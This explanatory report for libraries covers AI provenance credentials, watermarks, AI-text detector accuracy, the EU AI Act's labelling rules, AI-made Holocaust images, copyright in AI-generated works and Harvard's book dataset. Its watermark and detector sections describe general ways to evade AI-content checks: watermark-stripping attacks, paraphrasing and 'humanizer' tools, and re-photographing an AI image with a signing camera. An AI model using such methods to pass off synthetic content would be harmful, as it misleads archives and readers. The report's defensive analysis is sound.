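These are reasons to limit where unreviewed records go, but not to keep a whole backlog hidden from readers. A library could publish the records in its own catalogue with a visible note, and keep them out of WorldCat until someone checks them. It could enter the AI's topic words as ordinary keywords, which have a separate field in MARC, so that a wrong guess would still affect keyword searches but wouldn't corrupt the lists of official headings. Cataloguers could review sensitive collections before release and the rest afterwards, starting with the records that readers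 open most often.

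## Provenance marks and AI detectors

A note marking a catalogue record as AI-written often gets separated from the item the record describes. Someone who downloads a photograph from a library's website and posts it elsewhere usually leaves the record behind. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, trace this problem to the 2010s, when copies of library collections began to circulate on social media and other platforms without their records.

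A library can attach an item's history to the file or run a detector, which estimates from the finished item whether an AI model made it. Attaching the history works best for photographs, sound and video. For e-books and papers, libraries mostly have to rely on detectors and on what the supplier declares.

### How a content credential works

Content credentials, which are signed data about how a file was made, are the best-known way to attach a history to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group led by technology companies, publishes the standard for them. Google's Pixel 10 phones, some Sony cameras and several Adobe programs support it at least partly, so archives will receive photographs with credentials even if they never create credentials themselves.

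Suppose a library scans a 1912 photograph of a street market. Under the process that C2PA describes, four things happen:

1. The scanning software computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same one.
2. The software lists claims about the file, such as the date of the scan, the equipment and any colour correction. If a generative model made or altered the picture, a field called digitalSourceType identifies that. The hash goes into the list too.
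3. The software signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. The signed list is the credential, and the software usually embeds it in the file.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the list. It then uses the signer's public key to check that nobody has changed the list, and looks for the signer on a register of trusted signers.

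Certificates for signing keys expire, which could be a problem for an archive that keeps files for centuries. C2PA addresses this with a time stamp from a trusted outside service. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software can use the time stamp to confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing, even if it has since expired.

### Cropping, migrating and uploading one photograph

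The library keeps its scan as a TIFF, a large format suited to preservation. A staff member then crops out the torn border. If the editing program supports content credentials, it computes a new hash and signs a new credential, which lists the full scan as an "ingredient". The program also checks the scan's own credential and saves the result. Later readers have to rely on that result because they can't recompute the full scan's hash from the cropped file.

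An editing program that doesn't support credentials may delete an image's existing credential or leave it in place. If the credential stays, the edited image no longer matches the hash in the credential, and the check fails. The failure shows only that something changed, so a harmless crop gives the same result as a pasted-in face. If someone later opens the cropped file in a program that supports credentials and signs it again, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

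Next, the library converts the cropped TIFF to a JPEG for its website. The two pictures look alike, but the files contain different data, so their hashes differ. Software that supports credentials can again sign a new one linked to the earlier ones; otherwise that link is lost.

Finally, a reader posts the JPEG on a site that strips its metadata, including the credential. C2PA has a remedy called a soft binding. The library can embed an invisible watermark in the picture or save a fingerprint, a compact description of how it looks. A reader's software can then use either one to find the credential in an online database. This works only if the library set it up beforehand, the database still exists and the reader's software checks it.

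| Step | Embedded credential | Watermark or fingerprint | Library's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop in supporting software | Replaced by a new one linked to the old | Usually still works | Kept, if staff log the crop |
| Crop in other software | Deleted, or fails the check | Usually still works | Kept, if staff log the crop |
| TIFF to JPEG | Replaced or lost, depending on the software | Usually still works | Kept |
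| Upload to a site that strips metadata | Lost | Often still works | Kept, but the copy doesn't point to it |

The library's own record survives best because it never leaves the library. Archives have long kept such records in PREMIS, a format that lists what happened to a file, when, and which person or program did it. A researcher who suspects that a copy of the market photograph is fake can compare it with the library's version, but must first find out which library has the photograph.

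### Who vouches for the file

In 1917 two girls in Cottingley, Yorkshire, photographed paper fairies, and many adults believed the fairies were real. A library could scan one of those photographs today and give the scan a valid credential. The signature would show that the signer vouched for the scan and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the fairies were real.

AI images allow a similar trick. Someone could display an AI-generated image of a street market on a good screen, photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, and get a valid credential for the photograph. Murray and Sternfeld leave it to researchers and subject specialists to judge whether a source's contents are true, as archivists always have.

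The software or hardware that made a file normally signs it with its own key, and the core standard doesn't identify people or institutions. A reader might therefore learn from the signature which company made the scanner but not which library used it, unless the library added an identity statement through one of the standard's extensions.

Signatures can also mislead if somebody steals the signing key. According to FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft guideline from American federal agencies, the thief could give any file misleading provenance that would pass the standard checks until the certificate was revoked.

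A missing credential does not show whether a picture is real. The file may come from an older camera, or a website may have stripped its metadata. Nearly all archival photographs predate the standard. C2PA warns against drawing conclusions from whether a file has a credential, but the World Privacy Forum notes that a missing one can still count against a picture when people use the system to judge trust.

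### What libraries and archives have worked out so far

The Library of Congress's internal AI working group started a community group on C2PA in January 2025 with government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the questions the group's members want to answer: whether C2PA can show that an archive's redacted copy of a record is authentic, whether it can help to document the accuracy of an image of a historical map, and what an archive should do when a donated file already has a credential.

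In a comment on their announcement, a reader said that attackers can forge C2PA metadata and that simpler, more robust methods exist. The library replied that C2PA was only one option. By February 2026 the group had widened its scope to include other methods. In its white paper, Murray and Sternfeld treat C2PA as an extension of archives' existing practice.

The white paper also acknowledges drawbacks. Small institutions would need new systems and training, and could come to depend on outside companies for checks that their staff don't understand. Credentials can also reveal too much. A photographer's name, the time and the exact location help show where a picture came from, but they could endanger someone who photographed a protest and later gave the pictures to an archive.

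FADGI's draft, published for comment in August 2026, defines four levels of readiness for addressing these concerns. For recording the use of AI, for example, an institution at the first level decides when a record is needed. At the second, staff note AI use in the records they already keep, such as PREMIS metadata. At the third, they require standard fields for details like the model and its version. At the fourth, they check whether the fields are filled in and separate information they have verified from information somebody only asserted. Even the fourth level doesn't necessarily require outside verification, so a library could reach it without C2PA.

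The draft also adds a category, "AI-modified", between AI-assisted and AI-generated. The scan of the market photograph is AI-assisted if software only corrects its colours. If a model fills in a torn corner, the scan is AI-modified, because most of the picture still comes from the original. The distinction is useful for archives because the filled-in corner could contain a shop sign that never existed.

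For most libraries, the cheapest worthwhile step is probably to make sure their own software doesn't strip credentials from incoming files. Signing every scan is harder to justify at this stage. Signing makes more sense for pictures that people are likely to copy and dispute, and for institutions that can afford to keep renewing the system.

### Watermarks, and why plain text is the hardest case

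A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. An image generator can slightly adjust pixels in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. The pattern often survives cropping and re-encoding, which would destroy an embedded credential. A watermark can still be removed. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) cites attacks that pushed detection rates for three leading kinds of image watermark below 50%.

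Text can carry a watermark too. In one well-known method, a secret rule splits the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half before the model chooses each word, and the model favours the green words. A detector then uses the same rule to count the green words in a text. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations too high, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

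Plain text is the hardest format to mark. A picture has millions of pixels that a program can adjust without anyone noticing, while a 200-word passage offers only 200 choices, and many of those are forced. After "the capital of France is", the model can't replace "Paris" with a word the watermark favors. Paraphrasing the passage, by hand or with another model, also replaces the words that carried the watermark. A credential embedded in a PDF is lost when somebody copies the text into a new document. A publisher can also use a model that adds no watermark.

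### How accurate AI text detectors are

An AI detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Software makers can usually reduce one error rate by accepting a higher rate of the other, so a claim of "99% accuracy" means little without both rates.

The best detectors have become much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages, including extracts from novels, and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram, the detector used in the studies of Amazon's e-books, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing a lot of AI text. The open-source detector did far worse. When the researchers put the AI text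 through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, Pangram remained accurate, but GPTZero, another of the commercial detectors, missed about half or more of the text.

Edited text is harder to classify. Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi tested twelve detectors on human-written texts that models had polished to different degrees (*Almost AI, Almost Human*, 2025). When GPT-4o had made only minor changes, each detector flagged between roughly 10% and 75% of the texts. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the library's rule. Under the Wisconsin consortium MORE's standards, a novel that a chatbot proofread is AI-assisted and acceptable, so a flag on it would be a false positive.

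Early detectors were especially unreliable for people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-generated. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Pangram reported a much lower rate in 2025, having wrongly flagged eight of some 25,000 texts by learners of English, or about 0.03%. But the company ran that test itself, and the test doesn't cover the common case in which a second-language author writes a book and then has a chatbot correct the English.

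Pangram also flagged almost none of the pre-ChatGPT books in Reimers and Waldfogel's 2026 study, but that result doesn't measure how many AI books the detector misses. The 2025 tests used older models, so the miss rate for books written with the best models of late 2026 could be higher.

### A worked example: 640 flagged books

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many books as AI-generated if most of the books it checks were written by humans. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

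Suppose 5% of a library platform's 10,000 e-books are AI-generated, which makes 500 AI-generated books and 9,500 human-written ones. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-generated books and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones would flag 450 and 190 respectively. About 30% of the 640 flagged books would be human-written, even though the detector was wrong about only 2% of human-written books. It would also miss 50 AI-generated books.

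The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the books are AI-generated. If 60% were, the same detector would flag 5,400 AI-generated books and 80 human-written ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be wrong. A library could therefore trust a flag much more on a newly uploaded book from an unknown aggregator than on a novel from 2015. A lower false positive rate also helps. If 5% of the books were AI-generated and the false positive rate were 0.5%, about 48 of the 498 flagged books would be human-written, or just under 10%.

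This is a good reason not to remove books automatically, but the detector is still useful for deciding which books to examine. If inspecting a book takes 15 minutes, staff would need 2,500 hours to look at all 10,000 and only 160 hours for the 640. They should check facts that don't depend on the prose, such as whether the author exists. A second detector would help less, because it may well misclassify the same books.

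Some people are also good at recognizing AI-generated prose. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. Few librarians have had that much practice, and five readers per book would be expensive, but the result suggests that training a few staff could be worthwhile.

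### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Detectors would matter less if AI companies and publishers marked their output. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some of them to do so.

The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, must label deep fakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, which cites Article 50(4). A deep fake here means a generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles a real person, place, object or event and would falsely appear authentic.

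Both duties have exceptions. Providers needn't mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing. Deployers needn't label public-interest text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A discreet notice is enough for deep fakes that are evidently artistic or fictional.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That grace period has now ended. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that content circulating before 2 August doesn't need marks, though the Commission recommends adding them where technically feasible. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according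 to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

A code of practice on marking AI-generated content came out on 10 June. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is one way to show compliance. On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) approved the text of its guidelines on Article 50, which it would formally adopt once all the translations were ready.

Libraries that only hold or display AI-generated material probably have no labelling duty under Article 50(4). The legal definition of who must label depends on using the AI system, and a library that lends an AI-generated novel or archives a politician's deep fake hasn't used one. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* instead describes the duty as resting with organisations that publish or distribute content, which could be read to include libraries.

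A library may have to label content that it generates itself. If staff used AI to turn the 1912 market photograph into a realistic video for an exhibition, the library would be a deployer and the video would probably count as a deep fake, which needs a label. AI-written captions about a matter of public interest would also need a label, unless an editor had reviewed them and taken responsibility for them.

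Article 50 will probably do little about AI-generated e-books. Its labelling duty for text doesn't cover novels, because they aren't published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a publisher of health guides can avoid the label through genuine editorial review. The chatbot's original output should contain the provider's mark, but paraphrasing may remove it. Libraries will get more help with images, where marks are harder to remove and the labelling duty is broader.

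### AI-made pictures of concentration camps

In an open letter to social media companies on 13 January 2026, German memorial sites asked for such labels because fabricated pictures are competing with the photographs in their archives. The Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes invented scenes of reunions between prisoners and liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire. More than 30 memorials, foundations and initiatives backed the appeal, according to FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026). One was the Arolsen Archives, which holds records on victims of Nazi persecution.

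Some of the pictures come from content farms that want advertising money, and others from people trying to rewrite history. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, pointed to images of well-fed prisoners that make the camps look less terrible. The signatories also fear that people who see many fakes will start to doubt genuine historical documents.

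They asked platforms to search proactively for AI content that distorts history, let users report it as misinformation, and stop paying the accounts that post it. They also asked platforms to label all AI-generated content, remove anything that breaks the labelling rule, and work with archives, memorials and other experts to improve detection.

In CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (2026), the historian Iris Groschek said that by late January TikTok had replied that it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money, but that no American company had answered. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the call for labels and removals.

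Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* examined 50 AI-made images and 50 videos posted on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Facebook's owner, Meta, had labelled 52% of the images but only 16% of the videos. Overall, 56% of the posts had no AI label from either Meta or the account. The non-random sample concentrated on the Neuengamme camp and limited posts from the busiest accounts, so these percentages may not hold for Facebook as a whole.

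No post in the sample went viral. The median was 115 likes, and Possin thinks the number of posts matters more than the reach of any single picture. He also found that the posts more often romanticised the camps than played them down, a different distortion from the one Wagner described. A third showed solidarity among prisoners, and 28% showed grateful survivors with their liberators. Sixty-one of the 100 were in black and white. A student looking for pictures of a liberation could easily mistake one of these for an archival photograph, especially as many posts had long captions naming a real camp.

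Nearly all of these posts date from before Article 50 applied, so repeating the study in 2027 would be a fair test of whether the law has changed anything. The law can require anyone who generates a picture for professional purposes to label it, but anonymous accounts may be hard to trace. Platforms are easier to find, so the memorials wrote to them.

Labels on fakes also don't help a reader confirm that an unlabelled photograph is genuine. Archives could digitally sign their scans of photographs from Nazi camps, and readers could then trace a signed copy back to the archive. But many genuine copies already circulate without signatures. If people came to believe that every real photograph has a credential, Holocaust deniers could dismiss those copies because they lack one.

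## Copyright in AI-generated works that libraries hold

A content credential can record that a model made a picture, but not whether anyone owns the copyright in it. Libraries need to know whether an AI-generated work is under copyright before they put it online or tell readers they may copy it. Copyright depends on the country and on how much a person contributed to the work. The leading American case concerns a picture whose owner insisted that no human had created it.

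### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image of railway tracks running through overgrown arches. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) dates the application to May 2019, but his own complaint, in the *Thaler Appendix to Appeal* (2024), gives November 2018. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. He gave "Ownership of the machine" as his basis for owning the copyright, according to the *District court decision affirming refusal of registration*.

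The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler asked it to reconsider twice, agreeing each time that the AI had worked autonomously but arguing that the law shouldn't require a human author. He also argued that he should own the picture as employers own the copyright in their staff's work. The Office's review board replied that he had no contract with the machine.

A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The machine had never held a copyright, so it had nothing to pass on to Thaler. The appeal court agreed on 18 March 2025, relying on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The judges thought the Act as a whole made sense only if authors are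 people, while acknowledging that many authors have no children.

No judge on the full appeals court asked for a vote on rehearing the case (D.C. Circuit, *Court of appeals order denying panel rehearing en banc*, 2025). On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That ended the case, but it doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts.

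Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeal court didn't consider this argument because he had raised it too late. The case therefore doesn't settle what happens when someone prompts ChatGPT and claims to be the author. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025) predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since applicants can name the AI's user as the author. But the Copyright Office has also refused to register some AI-generated images when the applicant named a human author.

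### How much a person must contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, because prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright doesn't cover.

The U.S. Copyright Office tested how much a prompt controls the output by asking Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling dice again, and says the effort doesn't matter because copyright protects original expression, not hard work.

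The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as authorship. Their argument is probably stronger now that image generators follow instructions more closely. The Office accepts that better control could change its conclusion, but notes that some systems rewrite prompts internally, which gives the user less control. Courts don't have to adopt the Office's view.

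A person can still hold copyright in part of an AI-generated work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The US Copyright Office registered only the drawing that remained visible in the result. For Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images. Likewise, a person who edits a chatbot's chapter can hold copyright in the changes but not in the sentences left alone.

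Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that authors who include AI material in a larger work can often register the whole work. However, registration of the whole work does not show that copyright covers every part of it.

The Copyright Office registered one heavily revised AI image and refused another. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey had made by repeatedly selecting areas of an AI-generated picture and regenerating them. Keirsey claimed only the selection and arrangement of the AI material. Jason Allen reported using at least 624 prompts, followed by editing in Photoshop, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He claimed the picture itself, and the Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated.

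Allen sued in Colorado. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compared his use of AI to using a camera, and the Copyright Office replied that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists filings up to 16 January 2026 but no ruling.

### Britain, China and India

British law has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988. The copyright belongs to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work and lasts 50 years from its creation. Thaler might therefore have had a better chance of securing copyright in the UK, although the country's Intellectual Property Office found no case law applying the rule to AI when it reviewed the rule in 2022.

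The UK government may remove the rule. Its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* proposed doing so unless evidence emerges of the rule's value, while keeping copyright for AI-assisted works. A commentary, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes this as keeping the rule under review "with a preference to remove the provision". On 13 October, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. British libraries should assume for now that the rule still applies.

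The Beijing Internet Court protected an AI image in November 2023. Like the US Copyright Office, it started from the principle that an author must be human. It found that a man who had used Stable Diffusion was the author because his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments expressed his personality. The US Copyright Office would probably compare the same process to re-rolling the dice and not treat it as authorship. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the decision.

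In India, the copyright office rejected an application that named DABUS, another of Thaler's systems, as the author, after he refused to change the authorship details. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that the office objected to the named author. Indian law treats the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author, so Thaler might have had a better chance of registration if he had named himself.

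Each country generally applies its own law to copying within its borders, so a library in Boston could be free to copy a picture that a library in Beijing could not. Guadamuz (2026) points out in *AI has no copyright?* that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright comes from famous refusals that are all American. He describes people announcing that they will copy AI-made videos because of this belief, but he thinks many of the characters in those videos were first created by traditional methods and would qualify for copyright. A librarian could make the same mistake by treating everything labelled as AI as free to copy.

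### One e-book, part by part

Suppose a chatbot writes 60 short articles about growing vegetables on a balcony. Ana, the publisher, chooses 24 of them, arranges them around problems beginners are likely to have, and writes a two-page introduction. Midjourney makes the cover from a single prompt.

| Part | United States | United Kingdom, under the 1988 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's articles | Free to copy | Probably in copyright for 50 years |
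| Midjourney cover | Free to copy | Probably in copyright for 50 years |
| Ana's introduction | In copyright | In copyright |
| Ana's choice and order of articles | In copyright if creative enough | In copyright if creative enough |

An American teacher could photocopy one article for a class or put the cover on a poster. Copying all 24 articles in Ana's order would be riskier, because she could own the copyright in their order even though she doesn't own it in the text. If she had put them in alphabetical order, she would probably own the copyright only in her selection. The Copyright Office doesn't usually accept a compilation of two or three items, so a book with three AI-written chapters might get no protection for its arrangement.

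This assumes that Ana did not edit the articles. If she rewrote some paragraphs, she could own the copyright in those changes, and the teacher would have no way to identify them.

### What the rights statement should say

Many digital libraries choose a standard label from RightsStatements.org, a scheme used by cultural institutions. None of its labels fits Ana's book well. "In Copyright" suggests that she owns the articles, while "No Copyright – United States" doesn't account for her introduction and arrangement. "Copyright Undetermined" is for items whose copyright status a library has investigated without reaching a conclusion. It would be the safest label for the whole book but wouldn't help the teacher.

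A short note would be more useful. It could read: "The publisher states that AI generated the articles and cover. US copyright probably does not cover them. The introduction and arrangement are probably in copyright. Other countries' laws may differ." Cataloguers could put this in MARC field 542, which is for copyright information. The note should include the source of the information, because the library usually can't confirm it.

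The publisher's ONIX codes alone aren't detailed enough to support such a note. A copyright registration can help, since applicants are supposed to exclude substantial AI-generated material from their claims. But an applicant's estimate of the human share, like the one for *Fatal Choice*, doesn't identify the AI-written pages.

### Can a licence restrict a text that nobody owns?

A contract can often restrict the copying of material that copyright doesn't cover, at least for people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeal court enforced a licence against a man who had bought a database of telephone listings and put them online, even though it assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings. If a library's contract with a platform forbids copying, the library may be breaking it by copying Ana's articles, whatever their copyright status.

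But a contract doesn't normally bind strangers, so someone who finds the articles elsewhere without accepting any terms can use them. American courts also disagree about how far a contract can recreate the control that copyright would have given. In 2022 another appeal court ruled that federal copyright law overrode the lyrics website Genius's claim that Google had breached the site's terms of service by copying song lyrics.

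Creative Commons licences, which are common in research repositories, rely on copyright. If a researcher puts a non-commercial licence on a dataset description that a chatbot wrote, the restriction probably has no effect in the United States. The repository can still display the licence but shouldn't treat it as proof that the depositor owns the text.

### When nobody discloses how the book was made

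When a recent book doesn't disclose whether AI was used, a library should normally assume that it is in copyright. An AI detector wouldn't settle the matter, because even a correct result doesn't show how much a person selected or edited. A library that copied the book in the mistaken belief that it wasn't protected by copyright could face a claim from a human author.

An uploader who hides the use of AI therefore gets much of the benefit of copyright without being entitled to it. Knowingly giving the Copyright Office false information can invalidate a registration, and someone who doubted the claim could challenge it in court, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a cheap cookbook.

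Invented authors make it harder to get permission or work out when copyright expires. Magda Tangy, credited with a fatty liver cookbook on Hoopla, appears to be fictitious, so a library can't ask her for permission or use her death date to calculate the copyright term. US copyright in a pseudonymous work generally lasts 95 years from publication, so a cautious library could treat such a book published in 2025 as protected until the end of 2120.

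### When an AI-generated book copies someone else's

An AI-generated book can also infringe another author's copyright, because the model may reproduce protected passages or the uploader may have asked it to imitate a particular book. A brief summary of Kristin Hannah's *The Women* is probably lawful, since copyright doesn't cover a novel's basic ideas, but a summary that retold every scene and kept much of the dialogue might infringe.

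To prove infringement, the copyright owner has to show that the new work took protected expression, not just that somebody used AI. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that Hachette had used AI to copy his art for Sandra Brown's book covers. The artist hadn't shown that the pictures were substantially similar.

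The uploader and publisher are the obvious people to sue, but they may be much harder to find than the platform or the library. American copyright law doesn't generally excuse accidental infringement, although a court can reduce some damages to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect it was infringing. A library that lends an infringing printed book may be distributing it unlawfully, because the usual right to lend covers only lawfully made copies. The library's liability is less clear for an e-book on Hoopla, because Hoopla stores and delivers the file. Libraries should check whether their contracts require the vendor to cover the cost of such claims.

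It is hard to establish whether anyone has sued a library over an AI-generated book, because a complaint may end with the book's removal rather than in court. Copyright owners have sued libraries over other works. In *Hotaling v. Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1997), an American appeal court held that a library distributes a work when it adds an unauthorised copy to its collection, lists it in the catalogue and makes it available to the public. The church had made the copies itself, so its defence was weaker than that of a library deceived by a publisher would be. Some later courts have doubted that making a work available is enough to count as distribution.

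Repositories have more protection because their users upload the files. An American repository can avoid damages for infringing uploads under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act if it registers a contact for complaints, promptly removes material after a valid notice and has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It must also act if it learns of an infringement in another way. If the uploader objects, the repository generally restores the file within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The European Union's Digital Services Act has similar rules for companies that host other people's files.

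This protection doesn't cover an e-book that librarians chose and put on their own server. They should still investigate a credible complaint quickly, because it would be hard to claim ignorance if they kept lending the book afterwards. A library could block public access while it compares the two books and, if the law allows, keep a restricted copy as evidence.

Governments are still considering who should be liable when AI output infringes copyright. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Consultation on copyright in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) lists this question as one of its three main topics.

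### Restoring and colouring old photographs

If the library's 1912 photograph of a street market is out of copyright, a plain scan of it creates no new copyright in the United States. A US court ruled in *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999) that exact photographs of public-domain paintings lacked originality. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has a similar rule for faithful reproductions of visual art.

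Using AI to remove scratches from a picture probably doesn't create a new copyright, because the aim is to reproduce the original faithfully and the software does most of the restoration. Colouring the picture adds something new, but in the United States it matters who chose the colours. The Copyright Office decided in 1987 that it could register colourised films if people had made enough creative colour choices. If a technician presses one button and a model chooses the colours, there is probably no new copyright.

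Copyright doesn't necessarily protect the changes an AI makes to a person's own photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI app had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the applicant had too little control over the result.

If the technician instead chose a colour for every coat and awning, the library might own the copyright in those choices, though not in the underlying photograph. Its claim would be weaker if the technician had matched surviving fabric samples, since the samples would then have determined the colours. In Britain, even the one-button version might get 50 years of copyright under the rule on computer-generated works, while that rule remains in force. A library that publishes a coloured version should link it to the plain scan, so that readers can reuse the photograph without working out who owns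 the colours.

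## Library collections as AI training data

An AI model can colour an old photograph or write about balcony vegetables because its developer trained it on earlier pictures and texts, and libraries hold many of both. Whether the developer could lawfully copy those works is a separate question from who owns the model's output. A library that receives a request for its scans also has to consider more than copyright. It may have agreed with a publisher to restrict access, and software that collects text without permission may already be straining its website.

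### Harvard's million books

In June 2025, Harvard released the text of nearly a million old books for AI developers and researchers. The scans came from Google Books, which began digitising Harvard Library's holdings in 2006. Google lets participating libraries download copies of their scans, and the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, set out to collect all of Harvard's. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) report that Google listed 1,075,899 volumes, of which they obtained 1,004,977. They suspect that Google never scanned at least some of the rest.

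The team looked up each volume's barcode in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library run by a group of universities, which also keeps a copy of Harvard's scans. It didn't investigate each book's copyright itself. HathiTrust listed 983,510 volumes as free of known copyright, at least in the United States, and 16,902 as in copyright. The status of another 75,353 was unknown, mostly because HathiTrust had no rights data for them. Harvard released 983,004 volumes, which were all those without known copyright except about 500 that had practically no text.

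A book in the public domain in the United States may still be under copyright elsewhere. American copyright in a French novel published in 1925 expired at the end of 2020, but if the author died in 1970, French copyright lasts until the end of 2040. Cargnelutti and colleagues consider this risk relatively low and leave users to check the law where they are.

Harvard's scanned collection contains 242 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is small by commercial standards, since Meta says it trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion, but the books are unusually long and varied. More than half of the volumes contain over 100,000 tokens each, which makes them useful for teaching models to handle long documents. Fewer than half are in English, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025), although European languages dominate. About 60%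 of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, so a model trained on the collection would learn a lot of obsolete medicine and the racism of the period unless its developers allowed for both.

Google's character recognition had left page numbers and chapter headings in the middle of sentences, and hyphens wherever a line of print had ended. To fix this, the team used Microsoft's Phi-4 language model to label about 235,000 lines from 5,000 random pages by type, such as heading, page number or part of a paragraph. The team then trained a much smaller program on most of those labels and used its predictions, together with some rules, to rebuild the paragraphs. The program's predictions matched Phi-4's labels on 71% of the lines held back for testing, and Phi-4's labels themselves contained errors.

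The program found only about 7 million page numbers in 335 million pages, so it must have missed most of them. But the clean-up did little damage, because it removed only about 1% of the characters and Harvard published the original text alongside the cleaned version.

### Harvard's terms and the models that followed

Anyone can use the collection's metadata. At the preliminary launch, people had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details to download the text. Harvard did not release the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries.

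A non-commercial licence can work as a contract with the people who accept it, even when the books are in the public domain. The restriction was meant to let Harvard find out who was using the books and what they needed.

Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the initiative. Burton Davis, a Microsoft lawyer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*, called it prudent to start with public domain data because it was "less controversial right now" than copyrighted work. Both companies were being sued over training data at the time, so they had an obvious interest in books they couldn't be sued for using. But the terms Harvard announced mention no exception for donors, and a small university lab could download the same text.

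*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti et al., 2026) lists three models whose developers have used the books. One is K2-V2, a reasoning model that anyone can download. The other two are "vintage" models, which contain no information about the modern world. TypewriterLM was trained on English text written before 1913, nearly 98% of it from Harvard's collection, and talkie-1930 was trained on text written before 1931.

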